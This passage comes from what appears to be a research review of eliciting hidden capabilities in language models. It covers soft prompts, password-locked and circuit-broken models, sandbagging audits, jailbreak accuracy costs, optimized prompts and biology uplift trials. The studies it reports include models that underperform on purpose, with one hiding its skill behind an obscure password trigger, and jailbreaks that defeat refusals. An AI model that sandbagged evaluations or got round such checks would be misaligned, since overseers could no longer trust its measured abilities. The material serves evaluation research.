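Limiting the number of vectors is still too coarse, because even the smallest possible soft prompt, a single vector, can supply about 400 bits, which is all that the answers to a 200-question multiple-choice test take. Kuratov and colleagues measured a gain of 396 bits on old books from one vector, even for Pythia 160M.

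A vector's capacity also differs between models, which complicates the use of conditional distance. On old books, one vector gave a gain of 431 bits in Pythia 410M and about 4,870 in Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the difference comes from the network that decodes the vector. When Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first layer and repaired it with a little extra training, one vector could recover only 97 tokens instead of 1,438. If a larger model needs fewer vectors for a task, the task may be closer to what the model already does, or each vector may carry more information. Comparing models by the estimated information in the prompt would therefore be fairer than by the number of vectors.

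An evaluator can reduce how much information a single vector can store by limiting how freely it can vary. In the failed transfer of the 256 directions, which were kept frozen, the trained weights provided an information gain of only about 36 bits, enough for the answers to 18 four-option questions. An evaluator could choose the directions using unrelated material and then train only the weights on the task of interest. A large improvement on hundreds of questions would then be hard to explain as a stored answer key.

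However, such a restricted prompt may also fail to bring out abilities that the model has. Tarasov and colleagues tested recall of passages, not the elicitation of skills. An evaluator would therefore need to check the method first on an ability the model is known to have.

### Requiring the prompt to be shorter than the output

Research on memorization offers a simple rule for deciding whether a text came from the weights. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, look for the shortest text prompt $x^*$ that makes a model $M$ produce an exact target text $y$. They define the adversarial compression ratio as

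$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where $|y|$ and $|x^*|$ are lengths in tokens. They count a text from the training data as memorized if the ratio is above 1, meaning that the prompt is shorter than the text it recovers. This excludes the case in which a user types a whole passage and asks the model to repeat it.

Nobody can check every possible prompt, so a search estimates the ratio. It starts with five random tokens and repeatedly replaces tokens to make the target more likely. If it succeeds, it tries again with one fewer token, and if it fails, it tries again with five more. The ratio it finds is a lower bound, because a better search might find a shorter prompt.

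In one example, two optimized tokens added to a request for a famous quotation made Llama 2 7B produce a specific 16-word quotation. With a vocabulary of 32,000, two tokens carry at most 30 bits, far too few to encode 16 words. Schwarzschild and colleagues then added an instruction not to give famous quotations. The model refused the plain request, but a short optimized addition still made it produce the same quotation. The instruction changed the model's tendency to give the quotation but did not remove its ability to do so.

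The rule has exceptions even for ordinary text. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that a chat model can respond to "count from 1 to 1000" with thousands of tokens that it has not memorized. Predictable prose may also need less information than its length suggests. At three bits per token, a 50-token passage needs 150 bits, which nine tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 could carry in principle. The ratio of output length to prompt length would then be above 5 without any memorization. In practice, searches don't find prompts that efficient, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found low ratios for texts posted online after the model's training. They also suggest stricter thresholds, such as the ratio that an ordinary file-compression program achieves on the same text.

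The rule fails if a vector counts as one token. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 792 tokens of random words from one vector, which would give a ratio of 792 for text the model can't have memorized. Counting bits corrects this. The 792 tokens take up about 13,400 bits at 17 bits each, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536. The ratio is then about 0.2, well below the threshold.

Measuring prompts in bits makes the test very demanding. One vector takes up as much space as about 3,860 tokens, so no soft prompt could show that a model had memorized a text shorter than that. Typed prompts are better for testing whether a model has memorized a passage because they hold much less information.

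The rule is less useful for skills, where the evaluator doesn't have one fixed text in mind, because a short method can generate any number of answers. If a soft prompt helps a model solve more problems than its vectors could store answers for, the evaluator can conclude that the vectors don't contain all the answers, but they might still have supplied the method.

### Trying the vector in another model

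In *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024) tested whether a vector trained for one model works in others, as one might expect if it contained a self-contained message. They used three systems that take text as input: one that generates images, one that finds objects in them and one that classifies them. They trained vectors to represent 40 visual concepts, such as a particular dog, and translated them between models with a linear map fitted on more than 40,000 words that the models shared.

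Most of the translated vectors worked badly. Vectors trained for the object finder achieved at most 30% of the performance of vectors trained directly for the image generator. Some common concepts did transfer, and vectors from the classifier reached up to 84% on one dataset. Translation lost fine details, such as the appearance of an individual dog.

Trabucco and colleagues also found that they could place a vector that produced the intended concept close to almost any word. One vector was nearest to "cat" but made the image generator draw a red vase. The models first processed such vectors much like the nearby word, and the intended concept appeared only in the last layers. These vectors resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes that exploit the quirks of one network.

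A vector that fails in a second model might be a short cue for knowledge in the first model's weights, or it might be an encoded answer that only the first model can decode, so the failure doesn't show where the content came from. These experiments used image systems, but they suggest that an evaluator should train new vectors for each model instead of reusing old ones.

### Running the same search on a baseline model

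A more direct control is to train new vectors for a model that lacks the ability in question, most simply an untrained network. Genewein and colleagues trained soft prompts of six vectors for a small transformer with random weights, using sequences of 50 coin flips. On new sequences of up to that length, the prompted network came close to the best possible predictions for coins of unknown bias, which required adjusting its predictions to the flips it had seen so far. Attention layers compute averages over earlier tokens by design, which may explain why six vectors were enough.

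This network would pass a test on new sequences despite having had no pretraining, so passing such a test can't show that a skill came from pretraining. The choice of baseline also matters, because soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. An evaluator who used one as the baseline for a transformer would have underestimated what the prompt and the transformer's architecture could achieve together.

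Genewein and colleagues tested the pretrained and untrained transformers on sequences of up to 200 flips, four times as long as those used to train the vectors. The pretrained transformer's predictions for a coin of fixed bias became only slightly worse beyond 50 flips. The untrained transformer was tested on coins of unknown bias and on a mixture of two coins, and its predictions got worse rapidly. The comparison isn't exact because the tasks differed, but it suggests that soft prompts should be tested on longer or harder problems as well as new ones.

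For a large language model, an untrained baseline is too easy to beat because it hasn't been trained to process the language in the questions. The ideal baseline lacks only the knowledge being tested.

Chen and colleagues had such a baseline. They used a dataset of questions about invented writers, so existing models could not have seen the answers. They compared the original chat models with versions fine-tuned on the dataset, and with fine-tuned versions that had then undergone one of seven unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a model. For each question, they trained input vectors to make the model produce the correct answer, doubling the number of vectors after each failure, up to 16. The table shows the average number needed.

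| Model | Never saw the answers | Trained on the answers | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.07 | 2.95 | 3.06 to 3.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.11 | 3.21 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The results varied widely between questions, with standard deviations of about three vectors, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, the search worked about as well on models that had never seen the answers as on models trained on them. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 training steps instead of 3,000, one or two vectors were enough to produce every answer. In this experiment, conditional distance measured how hard it was to make the model produce a given string, and showed almost nothing about what the model had learned.

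Chen and colleagues trained a separate prompt for every answer, which made it easy for the vectors to supply the content. A better test of unlearning would train one soft prompt on questions about some of the fictional writers and then ask the model about the others. The prompt could teach the model to answer questions of this kind, but it couldn't contain invented facts that were absent from its training examples. If the unlearned model answered more of the new questions correctly than the original model did with a soft prompt trained the same way, the extra correct answers would have to come from the unlearned model's weights.

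## Experiments on models whose abilities are known in advance

When a search gets an ordinary model to 60% on a test, nobody can tell whether it found everything the model can do or missed a great deal, because such searches are the only evidence of the model's abilities. Researchers therefore build models whose abilities they already know. They take a model that does well on a task and train it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, or they make it refuse questions it used to answer well. Then they check how much of the known performance a search recovers.

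### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it exhibit the capability. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary in a test of translating single words. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know any prompt that works.

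To hide a capability on purpose, they fine-tuned a model on two sets of examples at once:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\ y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \cup \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\ y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

Here $x$ is a question, $\pi^{\text{weak}}(x)$ is a weak model's answer and $\pi^{\text{strong}}(x)$ is a strong model's answer. After this training, the model imitates the weak model on questions without the password and the strong model on questions with the password on either side. For programming, the strong model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the weak model was Pythia 1B.

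The password gives the evaluator a ceiling to grade a search against:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{search}} - A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{password}} - A_{\text{locked}}}$$

The share of hidden ability that a search recovers depends on the model's accuracy when locked, with the password and after the search. If a model scores 10% when locked, 90% with the password and 70% after the search, the search has recovered 60 of the 80 hidden percentage points, or 75%. Newer work still uses the accuracy with the password as the upper limit. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that the password restores the original model's performance almost perfectly.

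Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. One answer can't teach a model to program, so the skill must already have been in the weights. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, required a few hundred examples, perhaps because the answer to a four-option question carries only two bits of information.

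Training on problems from one area of mathematics also unlocked the other areas, even when each area had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its full ability. An evaluator who can't supply good answers, for instance because no human expert can do the task, may therefore underestimate the model even with fine-tuning.

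Reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers, recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but much less in mathematics. The locked model in the mathematics experiment was imitating Pythia 1B, which almost never solves a problem, so training had hardly any successes to reinforce.

These models are less suitable for testing searches over prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to train them to resist clever prompting, so a prompt that unlocks one may be better evidence that the model was easy to unlock than that the search was effective.

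### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared prompting with methods that act on the model's internals. For this comparison, they strengthened the lock on some password-locked models by applying circuit-breaking. An ordinary lock only trains the model's answers to differ when the password is missing, while circuit-breaking trains its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, to differ too.

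The experiments compared fine-tuning with other methods, including few-shot prompting, prefilling and activation steering. Few-shot prompting puts several correctly answered questions before the real one. In prefilling, the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply so that it begins with a commitment to answer correctly. Activation steering leaves the prompt unchanged and adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs.

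On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both types of model, but steering did not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining methods seemed to work better than using one alone. Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can.

A later test on the same types of locked model gave less clear-cut results. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured the following accuracies on four locked Mistral models.

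| Locked model | Prefilled answer | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.0% | 57.8% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Password-locked, chat | 50.3% | 51.4% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 60.8% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Circuit-broken, chat | 25.4% | 28.1% | 34.0% | 29.4% |

Prompting beat fine-tuning by a wide margin on the password-locked models, probably because of the number of training examples. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four examples in their main experiments. If they did the same here, they used far fewer than the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple choice. Full fine-tuning results on the base model also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The chat model's score of 17.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, which suggests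 that the lock was still working.

The circuit-broken base model's score depended heavily on the prompt. It did about as well as guessing when the prompt contained five examples, but reached 60.8% with a prefilled answer. An evaluator who had tried only the examples would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about the subject.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in an evaluation, on ordinary models with no lock. They prompted the models to do badly and gave them a reason to, then tried to recover their MMLU scores.

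| Model | Told to do badly | Prefilled answer | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA on four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24.3% | 30.8% | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 67.8% | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.3% | 42.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 74.5% |

For Qwen3, adding five examples to the prompt worked better than training the model on four. For Llama 3.3, the same prompt scored only 20.0%, while training scored 74.5%. Four examples can't teach a model the general knowledge that MMLU tests, so the prompts had drawn out less than half of what the model could do. On Mistral, the five correct examples lowered the score.

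### When fine-tuning fails too

Hofstätter and colleagues found that steering failed, but this turned out to depend on how it was done. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, find the direction $v$ in which a model's activations differ most between its locked and unlocked states. Ordinary steering adds some amount in that direction. Reference-grafting removes whatever is there and writes in a fixed value:

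$$h \mapsto h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $v$ is a unit vector, and $t^{*}$ is the typical value of $h^{\top}v$ when the model is unlocked.

In one small Qwen model, this value was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. When Le and colleagues moved it gradually from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for about 61% of the distance, until the value was near +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero therefore recovered little accuracy on this model, and adding too small an amount would fail in the same way. A search that relies on gradual gains in accuracy could get more than halfway to unlocking such a model with no sign of progress.

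Reference-grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability on school science questions across eleven password-locked models, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. On password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, grafting recovered 94% and 99% for two Mistral models and 44% for a Gemma model.

Grafting, however, requires a few examples of the model's activations when it is performing honestly, and the easiest way to get them is to use the password. When Le and colleagues did not use the password at all, recovery on questions about hazardous knowledge fell to about 28%. *Activation Flow* (2026) describes a way to construct the missing activations from a small number of correct answers.

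Le and colleagues also built their own circuit-broken model. With the password, its accuracy was within four percentage points of the original model's, so it still had the ability. Grafting made the model slightly worse. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, and a soft prompt trained to work on all the questions recovered at most 2%.

Gradient descent didn't find a soft prompt that unlocked the model, even though the vectors for the short password's own tokens would have worked. (This assumes that the soft prompt could be placed where the password went and had at least as many vectors as the password had tokens.) Nordby's argument that hiding an ability from gradient descent should be hard therefore has at least one counterexample, although a longer or better search might have succeeded.

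Fine-tuning had worked on Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken models, so the rebuilt model may have a stronger lock. Either way, failed fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

The scoring method can also overstate how much ability is recovered. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability when scored only by which answer letter the model preferred. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery was 35% when only coherent correct answers counted.

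### A blind test

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could identify such models without being told. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password, and a blue team had to work out which two. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team had trained to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

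The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It gave each of the three innocent models a more than 90% probability of sandbagging, and judged only Cedar, one of the two hiders, fit for deployment. Cedar's mistakes looked genuine because it imitated an actual weak model.

In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. It now correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and cleared one model that wasn't, but it wrongly cleared Oak, the other sandbagging model, which it had run out of time to train on the relevant task. It finished with two of five correct. Later analysis showed that a single correct demonstration of the task being tested restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but demonstrations of tasks on which a model wasn't sandbagging didn't help.

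Training sometimes also improved the models that weren't hiding anything, so a gain doesn't prove that a model was deceptive. This is less of a problem when the goal is to measure how well a model can perform rather than to detect deception, because the higher score is informative whether or not the model was hiding an ability.

Oak's password was two-space indentation in the description of its software tools. Oak did well on hacking exercises with this indentation and badly with the usual four spaces. No one would try this by chance, and a search that varied only the wording of the questions would miss it.

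### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Its success is easy to overrate, because the model may comply and still give a bad answer. For most harmful requests, the answer is hard to judge, and there is no unrestricted version of the model to compare it with.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using questions with known answers. Before adding any refusals, they measured the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, which was 93.9% on school mathematics problems and 79.2% on multiple-choice biology questions. They then made the model treat these subjects as forbidden. An instruction was enough to make it refuse 99.6% of the mathematics problems, and in another version, fine-tuning made it refuse 95.5%. Finally, they applied eight types of jailbreak and checked the answers that came back.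 They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the accuracy before the refusals were added. JailUtil is the accuracy on the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. For Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics, one jailbreak had a tax of 91%, and only about 8% of the answers it forced were correct. The model still had the ability, because cancelling the instruction to refuse restored full accuracy. Fine-tuning the refusals away also largely preserved accuracy.

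The figures for the two subjects aren't directly comparable. A model that picks one of four biology answers at random gets 25% right, which is a tax of about 68% on a baseline of 79.2%. Random answers to mathematics problems would almost never be right, so the tax would be nearly 100%.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how good the answers were. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that one jailbreak gets an answer to 99% of the mathematics problems with a tax of 91%, while another gets an answer to only 20% with no tax. The first yields correct answers to about 8% of all the problems and the second to about 19%. (If a jailbreak works on only a few questions, these may also be unusually easy or hard ones, which makes its measured tax less reliable.)

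The researchers also tested refusals that a developer had built in. They reworded mathematics problems to sound criminal, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Because the rewording alone might have made the problems harder, they also wrote a harmless version about things like unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that version. Some jailbreaks then got answers to more than 99% of the criminal-sounding problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. In one example, the model correctly calculated a difference of 20 kilograms in the harmless version. In the jailbroken answer, it misapplied some of the pay rises and got 7.

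### Why a forced answer can be worse

Some jailbreaks change the request so much that the model is answering a slightly different question. The methods that altered the instructions most had the highest jailbreak taxes in the experiments of Nikolić and colleagues. Other jailbreaks leave the question intact but surround it with material the model has to process first.

The result also depends on the goal of the search. A search for inputs that produce a compliant opening, such as "Sure, the answer is", does not reward correct answers, so it does not favor inputs that leave the model's reasoning undisturbed.

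*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of performance lost to jailbreaking depends strongly on the model. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% on its highest reasoning setting. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mostly required recall. Longer additions to the input were also associated with larger losses. The extra material may cause small errors that build up over a chain of reasoning, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

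Nikolić and colleagues had found similar jailbreak taxes for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two studies used different jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result, as a determined attacker might. For a strong model, their newer result is the better guide. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

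Therefore, when a jailbreak forces a model to answer, neither a wrong answer nor a fluent one is good evidence of whether the model has the knowledge. An evaluator has to check whether the answers are correct to judge competence, and also needs to know how well the model performs without the jailbreak to judge how much the jailbreak reduced its performance.

### Unreadable prompts that act like readable ones

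Adversarial text optimization looks for the tokens that make a chosen output as probable as possible. Finding the very best prompt is hard in the worst case, as Yu and colleagues proved, but an evaluator can often make do with a good one. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used this objective to study how models read prompts. They took an ordinary prompt $p^*$, collected a set of outputs $d_1, \dots, d_n$ that the model gave in response, and looked for another prompt that made the same outputs likely:

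$$p = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

They compared prompts using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two prompts give the same distribution of outputs and grows as the distributions differ more.

For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", one result was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a divergence of 3.7 from the original. GPT-4 also tried to reconstruct the prompt from the outputs and suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4. The garbled prompt was closer to the original for the model, perhaps partly because it kept the request for two ways ("két" is Hungarian for "two"), although a person would find GPT-4's question closer.

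Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, removed one token at a time from optimized prompts and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. The behaviour depended mainly on a few tokens, mostly nouns and punctuation marks. In one prompt, removing the final full stop changed the behaviour about six times as much as removing any other token. Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern, but the optimized ones contained many more tokens that were rare in the training data.

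Optimized and natural prompts also differed inside the network, although they led to similar outputs. A simple classifier using only a small part of the model's activations could tell them apart with high accuracy. Setting those distinguishing activations to zero usually disturbed both types of prompt about equally, so there is little sign that optimized prompts depend on a mechanism of their own.

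An optimized prompt therefore seems to put the model in a state that ordinary prompts rarely cause. A developer might be able to detect such a prompt by monitoring the model's activations.

### Whether a prompt works on another model

Text prompts often work on models other than the one used to find them. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues took 100 garbled prompts found on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and had GPT-4 rate several models' replies from 1 to 3. Vicuna 7B itself got the top rating for 71 of the prompts, Google's Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Many of the prompts still contain key words from the original request, which may help other models infer the intended meaning. Within the Pythia family, prompts found on large models worked well on small ones, but prompts found on small models worked less well on large ones.

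Soft prompts usually fail this test. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained 80-vector soft prompts to make language models comply with requests they should refuse. They then tried the prompts on other models whose embeddings had the same number of dimensions and found them overwhelmingly ineffective.

They explain this with a simple model. Suppose that a network turns an input $x$ into internal numbers $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network uses a rotated version of the same numbers and rotates $w$ to match, so the two give identical outputs for every input. Any change to $x$ then affects both networks equally. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal numbers, the output of the first network changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and that of the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, where $Q$ is the rotation.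 For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and the most effective $\delta$ of a given length, the average size of the second effect relative to the first is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one.

Real models don't differ by a random rotation, and Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts can transfer between models whose internal representations are closely aligned. Text prompts don't need this alignment to transfer, so a text prompt found on an open model may be a practical threat to a closed one.

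### Whether planted abilities resemble natural ones

Some models have hidden abilities that no one planted. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier evidence that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Few such cases are known, so researchers create them deliberately.

A planted ability may be easier to recover than a natural one, because a password lock can be a simple switch, while a natural weakness might depend on the context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they usually trained the strong behaviour specially before hiding it, which may have made it easier to recover. To test whether a lock is easier to remove when it is added late in training, they used small networks that learned to apply chains of simple functions to lists of numbers. Networks that had the lock from the start of training took two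 to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that acquired it by fine-tuning, but the number was still small.

Locks also differ from one another. Le and colleagues compared models that sandbagged because of an instruction with models that had a password lock, and found that the important directions in their activations were almost at right angles to each other. A graft based on the instructed models recovered about 0% of what the password hid. Reinforcement learning had taught a third type of model to fail when the prompt suggested an evaluation, lowering its accuracy from 85% to 4%. Grafting worked on this model when the researchers built the graft from the model's own activations, but it mostly failed on a variant that wrote free text during training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that how well researchers can interpret a planted behaviour depends strongly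 on the training method used to plant it.

The bias can also run the other way, because circuit-breaking is meant to make an ability hard to recover, whereas a model that merely answers some users badly may need only a change of wording. Locked models are therefore more useful for showing that a search is weak than for showing that it is strong. A search that recovers everything from a password-locked model might still miss an ability hidden in some other way. But if it fails on a model that performs well with the password, it has missed an ability that was certainly there, so an evaluator has little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in an ordinary model.

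## What ordinary users manage to obtain

Even a search that recovers everything a model can do doesn't show what ordinary people will get from the model. Most users type a request in their own words, rephrase it a few times and stop. Some researchers study how close this brings people to a particular output. Others run uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with or without a model, to measure how much better they do with it than with the other resources available.

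### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

Vafa and colleagues split the shortfall between the best conceivable output and the one a user gets into two parts:

$$r^*_X - r(h) = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_S)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_S - r(h))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Here $r(h)$ is the value to the user of the output $h$ they obtain, $r^*_X$ is the value of the best output imaginable, and $r^*_S$ is the value of the best output in the model's producible set. An evaluator's search over inputs estimates $r^*_S$, not the value $r(h)$ that the user gets.

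Suppose a teacher wants a picture of a volcano and scores pictures from 0 to 10. A perfect picture would score 10, the best one the model can produce would score 9, and the one the teacher gets after several prompts scores 5. The producibility gap is the difference between the first two scores, which is 1, and the steerability gap is the difference between the last two, which is 4. A new model that could produce a picture scoring 9.8 would not help the teacher if they still ended up with a 5. The producibility gap would shrink to 0.2, but the steerability gap would grow to 4.8.

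A small steerability gap isn't enough either. A model that always drew the same picture would have no gap, because every user would get the best picture it could produce, but that picture might be useless to the teacher.

### Reproducing a model's own pictures

The steerability gap is hard to measure because researchers usually know neither what a user wants nor the best output the model could give. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling an output from a model and asking a person to reproduce it with the same model. They then know the person's goal and know that the model can produce it, so any difference between the goal and the person's result is part of the steerability gap.

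The test covered ten image generators, with 277 participants and 554 goal images. Each participant had five attempts to prompt the model and saw the result each time. Other people then compared the results with the goals. They found the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time and would have been "very satisfied" with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

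Poor descriptions explain only part of this. In 54% of cases, raters thought a participant's first prompt was a better description of the goal image than of the image the model made from that prompt. Participants also didn't know the seed behind the goal image, but letting them choose seeds made no significant difference.

The 60% figure comes from a task in which participants had to match one particular picture, so it doesn't estimate how often people are dissatisfied in everyday use. Someone who wants a birthday card, for example, would accept many different pictures. All ten models also date from 2024 or earlier.

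Some of the improvement over five attempts was probably luck, because anyone who makes five different pictures is likely to get one closer to the goal than the first. To estimate this effect, Vafa and colleagues gave a language model each participant's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing the goal or any results. With the same number of attempts as the participants, the best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement. With 20 attempts, the best achieved 87%. Much of what looks like skill in prompting may therefore be repeated sampling followed by choosing the best result. However, the study chose the best result by automatically scoring each picture's similarity to the goal image, which ordinary users don't have.

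A smaller study of five language models gave similar results. Sixty-two participants tried to make a model rewrite a news headline so that it matched one of 118 goal headlines. They couldn't use words that appeared only in the goal headline, which kept them from telling the model to repeat it. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and participants' last attempts were better than their first no more often than chance.

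### Changing the interface

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether people would do better if they didn't have to rephrase their prompts. In their interface, the user types one prompt and gets a picture. The program then makes two new pictures by slightly changing the first one's noise vector and prompt embedding. The user picks one of them or keeps the old one, and the process repeats. The more advanced version uses reinforcement learning to set the size of the changes at each step, based on whether the user accepted the last suggestion. It was trained on choices by a simulated user that always picked the picture closest to its goal.

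Five hundred people tried the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with five attempts each. The table shows the average gain in similarity to the goal from the first picture to the last, and how often the last picture was closer. One set of goals came from ordinary image captions, and the other consisted of geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe.

| Method | Captions: average gain | Captions: improved | Tiles: average gain | Tiles: improved |
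|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing pictures | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing pictures, with learned step sizes | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

The best method more than doubled the gain from rewriting prompts, although the model's weights did not change. A developer can therefore greatly change what users obtain without training the model further, because it depends partly on the software around the model.

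### Uplift on computer-based tasks

Uplift trials compare people who use a model with people who don't, so a trial can show a large gain even when users get much less from the model than it could produce.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from 2025. Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%.

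On a virology test, novices with access to AI models scored 27.7%, novices without access scored 5.1%, and experts without access scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them favors the novices.

Yet the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices who could consult models scored 25.3%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found questions from that test posted online.

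The trial was small. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the written questions, alternating between the two conditions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at prompting than most novices.

Other trials of planning and written work have given mixed results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI trial in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much larger effect with newer models. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. Developers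 seldom publish such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a bioweapons trial with human participants for only one, Anthropic, whose trial used groups of eight to ten people.

### Uplift in the laboratory

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether such models would help novices do the physical work.

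Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

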